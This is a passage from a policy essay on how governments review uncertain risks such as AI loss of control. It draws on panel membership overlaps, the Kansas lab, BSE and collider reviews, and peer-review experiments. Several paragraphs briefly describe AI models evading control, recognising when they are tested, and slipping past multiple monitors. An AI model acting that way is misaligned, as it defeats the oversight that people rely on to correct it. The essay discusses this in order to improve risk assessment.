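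In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he could help if OpenAI responded as the risk required. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results that they could verify.

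He is keeping his government post but will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The rule is strict and sensible, but it is a serious loss for the government, which hired him in 2024 to test models.

### Arvind Narayanan

Arvind Narayanan, the best-known sceptic among the eight British reviewers, has advised on the 2026 safety report without control over its text.

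Narayanan's influence is easier to see in American policy on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed that governments judge such a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as a search engine. Narayanan was the last of the paper's 25 authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. If an open model explained how to write a phishing email, an assessor using the paper's method would compare the explanation with the many guides already online, check how well existing spam filters cope, and ask for evidence of any additional harm. The group found that research on most types of misuse was insufficient to measure the marginal risk.

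A few months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, cited the paper and used the idea of marginal risk in its report on open models. The report advised the government not to restrict such models for now, but to monitor them and be ready to act. Many other people had argued for the same conclusion, so the paper may not have changed the recommendation, but it seems to have affected how officials reasoned.

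The marginal-risk approach is less neutral than it sounds, because a government that waits for evidence of additional harm will rarely restrict a model over a harm that has never happened. Narayanan would probably accept this. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should mainly make society more resilient to misuse and accidents, and warned that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make things worse. This is as much advocacy as Bengio's call for guardrails, and equally open, so a minister who gives Bengio's advice less weight because of his campaigning should treat Narayanan's the same way.

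### Whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Many scientists fear that they will lose authority if they take a political position. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* warns of this risk but also asks whether scientists who foresee a danger have a duty to speak. Researchers have run experiments to test whether taking a position reduces scientists' authority, though mostly in other fields.

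In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues showed each of 1,235 American adults a randomly chosen version of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The six versions ranged from reporting a research finding to calling for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five versions, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

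A different experiment found a larger negative effect. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told some of the 4,260 Americans in the study that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted Nature much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles about vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' views of Nature and scientists hardly changed.

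Together the experiments suggest that advocating a policy does little harm to a scientist's credibility unless people dislike the policy, but that taking sides in an election does much more. Neither experiment was about AI, and both measured the public's reactions. An adviser depends on the trust of a few ministers and officials, who may react differently, especially if the adviser has criticised them on television. The experiments also tested single messages, while Bengio has campaigned for years. Even so, the results don't support a general rule that scientists must stay silent to be believed.

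### The rules for Britain's chief scientific advisers

Britain treats employed advisers and outside advisers differently. A chief scientific adviser works inside a government department, gives evidence-based advice to its ministers, and challenges weak evidence from colleagues. As civil servants, these advisers must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires them to present the facts and options accurately and not to ignore inconvenient facts. Under the Code, they also must not obstruct a policy once ministers have decided on it, or disclose official information without permission. They can argue with a minister in private but cannot campaign publicly against the minister's decision.

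Outside advisers have more freedom, partly because of a dispute about drugs. In October 2009 the home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the unpaid chair of the government's advisory council on drugs. Nutt had argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. The home secretary said that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several other members of the council resigned in protest.

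The government then published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* (2010), which apply to independent advisers but not to chief scientific advisers. Under the principles, outside advisers may speak to the media and make their advice public, even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. They must make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain decisions that go against scientific advice and should not reject advice before it is published.

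Bengio's interviews would be acceptable under these rules as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, but Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at Britain's technology department, could not have given them. According to the list of nominees to the *International AI Safety Report*, in July 2025 Johnson was also Britain's nominee to the panel that comments on the report, and Canada and New Zealand were represented by Canada's chief science adviser and one from a New Zealand ministry. These advisers could explain the report to their ministers with first-hand knowledge of how the writers had reached its conclusions, but it would be harder for them to tell those ministers that the report was wrong.

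### How many people the panels share

Agreement between expert bodies means less when they share members, as the UN panel and the safety report do. The membership lists in the UN's *Panel Members*, the European Commission's page on its panel and the 2026 safety report, along with the names of the eight British reviewers, show the extent of the overlap.

| Bodies | People in both |
|---|---|
| British reviewers of 2023 and the 2026 safety report | 3 (Bengio, McDermid, Narayanan) |
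| British reviewers and the UN panel | 1 (Bengio) |
| British reviewers and the EU panel | 1 (Bengio) |
| Safety report and the UN panel | 4 (Bengio, Ludermir, Ravindran, Schölkopf) |
| Safety report and the EU panel | 4 (Andriushchenko, Bengio, Heintz, Stix) |
| UN panel and the EU panel | 1 (Bengio) |

The three panels have 106 different members between them. Nine had a formal role in the 2026 safety report, and six more, all on the EU panel, reviewed a draft of it, including that panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Bengio is the only person on all four bodies.

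These numbers understate the overlap in influence. Bengio has one of 60 votes on the EU panel but has the final say over the safety report. Mila, which helps to run the safety report's secretariat, says several members of its community also contributed to the UN report. Based on membership alone, agreement between the UN and EU panels would therefore be better evidence than agreement between the UN panel and the safety report, although both panels read much of the same research.

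Defenders of the overlap reply that few people are qualified. They are partly right, because assessing loss of control requires people who understand how companies train the most capable models, and many of those people work for the companies. But the UN chose its panel from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Not all the candidates can have been suitable, but the UN and the EU still filled 100 seats with only one name in common, partly because of the EU's nationality rules. A shortage of experts may explain why some specialists serve twice, but it can't explain why one man sits on so many bodies.

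Kahl suggests another explanation, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, where recognition attracts more recognition. When Britain appointed Bengio to chair the safety report, it cited his place on a UN advisory board as a credential. Outsiders can't tell whether the governments that appointed him later each judged him the best candidate independently or relied on earlier appointments.

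Panel members can also be close to their own governments. Yutaka Matsuo, Japan's member of the UN panel, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese cabinet. When the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, but this legal status doesn't guarantee that they will criticise an employer.

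Bengio's knowledge is valuable to every body he serves on, and none of this is a reason to drop him. Governments could instead choose someone else the next time they need a chair, or appoint a co-chair who disagrees with him about catastrophic risk. A minister who wants a second opinion on the safety report could ask a scientist who had no part in writing or reviewing it, and most members of the UN and EU panels would qualify.

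## Reviews of uncertain risks in other fields, and how they turned out

Nobody can yet check whether the panels on AI have judged the risk of loss of control correctly. Older reviews of uncertain risks in other fields are easier to judge, because the reviewers' comments are public, the outcome is known, or both. The four cases here concern an animal disease laboratory in Kansas, a forecast about Himalayan glaciers, "mad cow" disease in Britain, and two particle colliders. They show some of the ways expert review can fail, but not how often it does, because people mostly write about reviews that went wrong or dealt with something alarming.

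### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, New York, with a new one in Manhattan, Kansas, where scientists could study foot-and-mouth disease and other dangerous diseases in live cattle. Foot-and-mouth disease is highly contagious among cattle and pigs, and Kansas is a hub of the American livestock trade. After federal auditors questioned the department's work on how an escaped virus might spread, Congress ordered a risk assessment for the site. It asked the National Research Council, which organised expert studies for the US national academies, to review the assessment, and withheld the construction money until the review was complete.

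According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the council's committee commented on the department's work plan in March 2010, and the department accepted most of the suggestions. The committee received the finished assessment in June and asked the department further questions over the summer.

The department had concluded that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else. The committee pointed out that the department had never estimated that second risk, so it had no basis for the comparison. The department had also not calculated the risk over the laboratory's whole life. Its own estimates contradicted its conclusion, because they implied a chance of nearly 70% that an escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion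 to $50 billion. A constant risk of about 2.4% a year adds up to roughly that chance over 50 years.

The committee thought the true risk could be significantly higher. The department had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw virus into the air, and the university's veterinary clinics next door, which treat large numbers of sick animals. It had assumed that the authorities could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe. In the chapter *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the committee added that the outbreak model covered only seven states and ignored deer and feral pigs. It agreed with the department that human error would be the most likely cause of an escape.

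Congress told the department to revise the assessment and again withheld the money until a second committee had reviewed it. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) describes the very different results.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70%, for an infection outside the laboratory | 0.11%, for an accidental release |
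| Average chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Committee's verdict | "not entirely adequate or valid" | "technically inadequate in critical respects" |

The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in two years. More detailed building plans may explain some of the change. The committee called the revision a substantial improvement in method but did not trust the department's inputs.

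The department had assumed that workers' respirators would fail 2.5% of the time. The National Research Council committee checked the study cited for this figure and found that the failure rate was around 75%, among workers after Hurricane Katrina. For some routine procedures, the department had assumed a virus concentration at least 100 times too low. It had based its choice of virus data on a single paper from 1966.

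Such errors matter because the method multiplies many inputs. If four inputs are each ten times too low, the result is 10,000 times too low, even though no single input looks outrageous. The department had described its input values as conservative.

The risk assessment had also treated every failure as independent, which the National Research Council committee concluded could have led to a serious underestimate. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a single power cut can disable both, the chance may be close to one in 100.

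The revision's results were implausible. It put natural disasters at about 20 times the risk of ordinary operations, which implies that spills, mistakes and faulty equipment would release the virus about once in a million years. But the first committee had noted that foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory in 2007. The second committee said such low estimates did not fit experience with most complex industrial systems.

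The committee thought some of the department's estimates were too low, but it also thought the department had exaggerated the danger from earthquakes, partly by using a measure of shaking that suits tall buildings better than low ones. It doubted that workers needed respirators, because experiments with a couple of strains had found that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop people carrying the virus between animals. Workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the original 70%, so that figure may have been too high.

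After two reviews, Congress had good reason to distrust both the 70% and the 0.11% figures, but it had no better number because neither committee offered its own estimate. The second committee had time to examine only a sample of the accident sequences, and it could not reproduce many results because the department had presented its data poorly.

### What became of the laboratory

Congress had made the construction money depend on a completed review, whatever its findings, so an adverse verdict did not stop the project. Workers broke ground on the laboratory in 2015 and finished in May 2022, according to *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* (Chilson, 2026).

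The Department of Agriculture, which now owns the building, cites the 2012 review as an endorsement. On its web page *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility*, the department says the review found the design to "meet or exceed" modern standards. The committee thought the plans, then 65% complete, appeared sound. But the page omits the committee's verdict on the risk assessment, which Congress had asked it to judge.

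The estimates of the risk of an escape are still untested. In July 2026, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* reported that the laboratory was working only at the two lower biosafety levels. It did not yet have the registration needed to handle the most dangerous agents, so the lack of an escape so far is no evidence about the risk.

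The inspectors also found that Homeland Security had handed over the building without complete records showing that its systems worked. An outside review in 2023 had listed 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing items. According to Chilson, the problems involved the air supply and the sealing of rooms. The Agriculture Department expects to finish the repairs in June 2027. Events have supported the 2012 committee's warning more than either risk estimate. The committee had said that any estimate would hold only if people built and ran the laboratory as the assessment assumed.

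### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". According to the next sentence, they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then, although they cover only about 33,000.

*Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traced the IPCC passage to a 1999 article in an Indian environmental magazine. The magazine had garbled a prediction by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. The IPCC authors also copied a table from the magazine, including a division error that overstated one glacier's rate of retreat by a factor of about six.

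The claim stayed in the chapter through two rounds of expert review. In the first round, six experts commented on the section and none criticized it, according to The Hindu's report on the later inquiry. In the second round, several reviewers noticed that something was wrong.

| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The glaciers could not both disappear and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres | "Missed to clarify this one" | None |
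| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some western glaciers might be growing, with papers to support this | They could not get the papers and would consider them later | None |
| Government of Japan | Questioned how probable the melting was | They had made appropriate revisions | Added "likely" to one sentence but kept "very high" in the other |
| Another expert | Asked for data from other regions to support the claim that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking fastest | "Revised the section" | None |
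| Another expert | The section had only one reference | "More references added" | Added two, including a report by the campaign group WWF |

The authors indicated in eight of their replies that they had revised the text, but Banerjee and Collins found that it had not changed in five of those cases. The IPCC's (2006) record of comments on the chapter contains many replies such as "Appropriate editing undertaken", which could mean anything from a new paragraph to no change. Responses to comments are therefore useful only if someone compares them with the final text.

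No reviewer in that round seems to have objected directly to the year 2035. The claim was also hard to check because, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, neither draft that reviewers saw cited the WWF report. In MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), the geographer Graham Cogley recommended giving reviewers ready access to every cited source. The glaciologist Georg Kaser thought it would have helped if one of the many glacier experts who worked on the IPCC's volume on physical science had read the paragraph carefully. He says he warned the IPCC about it in 2006, before publication.

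The Indian government did get a related claim removed from the draft summary for policymakers. It called the sentence on shrinking glaciers "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The Hindu reasonably inferred that Indian officials had read the 20-page summary but not the long chapter, where the more extreme version remained.

An erroneous IPCC claim about Himalayan glaciers stayed in print for nearly three years. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* reported that the IPCC admitted in January 2010 that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The mistake did not affect the IPCC's main findings on climate change, but it badly damaged the organisation's reputation for careful checking.

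### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its committee of twelve, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged the process successful overall. But the council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that authors on a tight schedule might not consider comments carefully. Reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment, an average of a few thousand per chapter, and the authors had to document a response to every one.

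The committee recommended that each chapter's review editors pick out the most important criticisms for the authors to answer in detail. The authors would reply briefly to other points of substance and ignore corrections of grammar. The committee also urged review editors to use the authority they already had. Saltz's objection shows why this matters. He submitted his remark that the paragraph contradicted itself along with many corrections of commas and plurals, and the authors responded more to the punctuation corrections than to the objection.

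The committee also made recommendations that bear more directly on speculative risks. It found that some authors had reported "high confidence" in claims with little evidence, while others had assigned high confidence to statements too vague to refute easily. It advised authors to give a numerical probability only for a well-defined outcome with enough evidence, and to explain whether the number came from measurements, models or expert judgement. For other outcomes, it advised them to describe how much evidence exists and how far experts agree.

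The InterAcademy Council urged the IPCC to be as transparent as possible, but it kept confidential the comments from the twelve outside experts who reviewed its own report. Two monitors checked that the committee had considered those comments, a check that most AI reviews lack. The council's co-chairs, Dijkgraaf and Reddy, later said they looked forward to the IPCC taking all 22 recommendations into consideration, so the reforms were evidently still incomplete.

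### BSE in Britain

British vets first identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, whether BSE could harm people. None of the four specialised in this family of diseases. They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten meat from infected sheep for more than two centuries without any sign of harm, so the scientists expected BSE to behave the same way.

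In its report of February 1989, the working party judged the risk to people "remote", but added that if it was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". These statements are consistent, and together they made a good case for cheap precautions. The working party had already advised the government to destroy visibly sick cattle. It also wanted manufacturers to keep certain offal out of baby food, but it did not explain why older children and adults could safely eat it. Ministers went further, banning the riskiest offal from all human food starting in November 1989.

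In public, however, ministers and officials relied on the reassuring half of the report. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might cross between species more easily than scrapie did. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

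A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000. It found that the government had not lied, since ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that they campaigned to reassure the public, which the inquiry called a mistake. For years, people had cited the Southwood report as scientific certainty when it was a provisional opinion. The inquiry also concluded that BSE had probably not come from scrapie, which removed much of the basis for the original comparison between the two diseases.

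The word "remote" made this misuse easier. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use today, a "remote chance" can be as high as 5%. Few ministers would have fed beef to their children on camera if their advisers had told them it had a one in twenty chance of carrying a fatal disease. The working party may have meant a much lower figure, but it did not give one. It also did not say what new evidence should make the government reconsider, though a case like the sick cat would have been an obvious example.

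### Two particle colliders

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, could destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Critics asked whether this might create a black hole, change the state of empty space, or produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

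Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to investigate. They argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that all three outcomes were extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also noted that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray impacts at comparable energies.

Cosmic ray collisions with the Moon differ from those in a collider because the particles they produce fly on into the Moon at great speed and might break up, while a collider can leave such particles almost at rest. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in space. Dangerous strangelets from these collisions would have drifted into stars and made them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to be common. The theorists put the chance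 of disaster below 2 in 100 million.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this limit was too high to be reassuring by itself. With six billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million corresponds to an average of 120 deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven report corresponded to 60,000. These were upper limits, and theoretical arguments suggested a much lower risk, so Kent did not claim that the collider was that dangerous. He criticized physicists for deciding for themselves how small a risk to everyone else was acceptable, without looking at how society treats other hazards.

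Others objected to the choice of reviewers. The American judge Richard Posner complained in *Catastrophe* (2004) that the Brookhaven group consisted of particle physicists with an interest in seeing the experiments go ahead, one of which Busza led. The physicists could answer that they would die too if they were wrong, and that anyone with the training could check their published reasoning. Both replies have some force, but people who are enthusiastic about the same work may overlook the same risks. Brookhaven could easily have included an astronomer, a risk analyst and a physicist from another specialty.

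CERN did somewhat better with its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider. It commissioned studies in 2003 and 2008. Five people wrote the second study, and most of them worked at CERN, but a committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council reviewed and endorsed it. In a separate paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that the usual theory was wrong and that tiny black holes would not evaporate. They calculated that such black holes would then have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see. This is a particularly good way to argue about a speculative risk, because the conclusion holds even if a major assumption is wrong. The reviewers were still nearly all physicists.

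Both colliders have run for years without a disaster. That is reassuring but doesn't prove that the safety estimates were right, since a machine with a one in a thousand chance of destroying the world would probably have run safely too. The Large Hadron Collider's first serious accident, in September 2008, was an ordinary equipment failure. Nine days after the first beam circulated, a faulty electrical connection caused a large helium leak and shut the machine down for more than a year.

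### How far these cases apply to AI

The Kansas committee could find the mistake about respirators because the department had written down each step and each number. A reviewer can't correct the 2026 safety report's phrase "uncertain likelihood" in the same way. A government could ask its assessors to divide loss of control into steps, such as whether a model would try to evade control, whether monitors would notice, and whether people could then stop it. Each expert would give a probability range for every step. This might show that Bengio and Narayanan disagree about only one step.

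Multiplying those ranges together and publishing the result would be a mistake. The Kansas estimate changed a thousandfold even though engineers have long experience with filters and airtight rooms, and the second committee considered risk analysis methods mature enough for the job. The methods for AI are much less mature. The independence problem is also worse for AI, because a virus doesn't respond to the safety plan, whereas AI models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model capable enough to get past one monitor may well get past the others for the same reason.

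AI also lacks the settled theory that made the collider reviews persuasive. Physicists could combine well-tested laws with evidence from billions of years of cosmic rays. No comparable theory predicts what goals or abilities a model will have after further training, and there is no natural evidence about advanced AI. AI assessors are closer to the position of Southwood's working party, which reasoned from scrapie, the nearest familiar case. People have so far regained control of AI agents, which is useful evidence, but it could mislead assessors as scrapie did if later systems differ in some important respect.

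The complaint about physicists with a stake applies more strongly to AI, because an employee of an AI company might lose a fortune, whereas a physicist who delayed a collider might lose some years of research. The Kansas case suggests that governments can reduce the problem by adding reviewers from neighbouring fields. Much of what the second committee found there, such as a misread study or optimistic guesses multiplied together, did not require a specialist in foot-and-mouth disease.

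The speed of AI development is a harder problem. Congress had time for two full reviews of the Kansas laboratory because it had not yet been built, and more than a decade later the laboratory still cannot handle the most dangerous diseases. The IPCC corrected its glacier forecast 25 years before the forecast date. A company can replace an AI model within months, so by the time a careful review is finished, it may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. Reviewers could at least state which changes would mean their conclusions no longer apply, such as a model becoming able to reliably detect tests or gaining permission to act without supervision.

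Congress was also paying for the Kansas laboratory, so it could withhold the money until the experts had reported. Governments mostly lack this power over AI because private companies pay for frontier models. A government that wanted the same power would need a law that lets it delay a training run or a release. It would also have to decide in advance what happens if the reviewers' verdict is unfavourable, which Congress did not do.

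## Experiments on what reviewers find and how expert groups judge

In the first round of the IPCC's review, six experts commented on the section about Himalayan glaciers, and none criticised it. Experiments suggest that such lapses are fairly normal. Researchers have planted errors in scientific papers and sent the papers to qualified reviewers, who missed most of the errors.

### Planted errors

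Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step changed how many weaknesses they found. A government may still want to name its reviewers so that readers can look up their interests, but it shouldn't expect naming reviewers to make them more thorough.

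A larger BMJ trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training improves reviewing. About 600 reviewers were sent three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the benefit was no longer clear. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that, across all groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers.

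These averages may understate how many errors reviewers can find, because some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

In another study, reviewers received an invented manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% did not notice that its results did not support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. The first Kansas committee caught this kind of mistake, but it had a whole summer and could question the department. BMJ reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

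Good reviewers are hard to identify from their CVs. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted better reviews.

Assigning one reviewer to check for missing information seems to work better than reminding reviewers to use a checklist. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials, concludes that emailing reviewers to remind them to use a reporting checklist probably makes little or no difference. But when Cobo and colleagues (2011) added a reviewer who looked for checklist items missing from the papers, 43% of those papers improved, compared with 20% of papers that had only the usual reviews. The trial was small, and the gain in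 average quality was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned.

Using several reviewers should also help. If eight reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of spotting any given error, together they would catch about 94% of the errors. Real panels will do worse because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

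### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), according to the figures in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

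Some of this disagreement is harmless, since many papers were borderline. But for 24 papers in 2021, one committee unanimously wanted to accept and the other unanimously wanted to reject, so a reader who saw only one committee would have seen a perfect consensus. The committees also differed over which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. Flagging ethical concerns is closer to the work of an AI risk panel than deciding which papers to publish, and the committees agreed on it much less.

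Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. They also found that scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

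More agreement between committees would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly.

### AI as a reviewer

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again did not help, but adding different models did. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions of something the paper needed.

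Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best AI reviewer found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine learning papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. In astrophysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a review and 37% when given detailed instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 37% to 53%, and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Among these AI reviewers, the weaker ones gained most from detailed instructions.

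The researchers' own system had to fetch and read the works a paper cited. In astrophysics it caught 47% of the planted misquotations, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models' training seemed to have already covered the literature. The Kansas committee also found the respirator mistake by reading the cited study.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the BMJ's, because the errors were different and the new studies had no human reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms that people and AI systems had made of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists considered 92% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI systems. But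 the AI systems' correct criticisms were more often important. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs of comments, compared with about 3% for two people. Agreement among three AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people. These studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the newest systems probably find more.

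AI review is also cheap. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper. In a survey of the conference's reviewers and organisers, 47% of respondents agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

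A government that bans its reviewers from using AI can't assume they will comply. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a complete ban at the machine learning conference ICML admitted using a language model anyway. A randomised comparison of the ban with a more permissive rule found almost no difference in scores or decisions. For a confidential government draft, the greater worry is that a reviewer might paste it into a commercial service.

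### Open discussion and Delphi rounds

Experts who meet to discuss a draft usually end up agreeing more, but their judgments may not be more accurate. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees scored the same papers, and reviewers could revise their scores after reading the authors' replies and discussing the paper within their committee. If this had helped each committee see a paper's real quality, the two committees' scores should have become more alike. The correlation between them barely changed, rising from 0.575 to 0.586.

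Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) had four panels of experienced reviewers assess the same medical grant applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels.

The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts give anonymous estimates, a coordinator sends back a summary with reasons, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at RAND, an American research institute. In an early exercise, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and by the end the highest was only about twice the lowest, though the estimates were never tested against a real attack.

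Delphi has done fairly well where researchers could check the answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons, with two ties, and ordinary discussion groups in five of eight, also with two ties. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. Fred Woudenberg concluded in 1991 that Delphi was no more accurate than simpler methods, and that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. Anonymity removes the pressure to please a senior colleague, but an expert who sees that everyone else said 10% may still move towards 10% without learning anything.

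### One IDEA round, with invented numbers

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer form of expert elicitation, which covers structured procedures for obtaining estimates or probabilities from experts. Unlike traditional Delphi, it lets the experts talk to each other, but only after each has given a private estimate. They then estimate again in private, and the organisers average the results without requiring the experts to agree.

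Suppose a government asks five experts how likely it is that AI agents will break into outside organisations' computers in at least five confirmed incidents next year. Each expert gives a best estimate and the lowest and highest probabilities they consider plausible. The numbers here are invented.

| Expert | First estimate (range) | Second estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% (5–20) | 15% (5–30) |
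| B | 20% (10–35) | 30% (15–50) |
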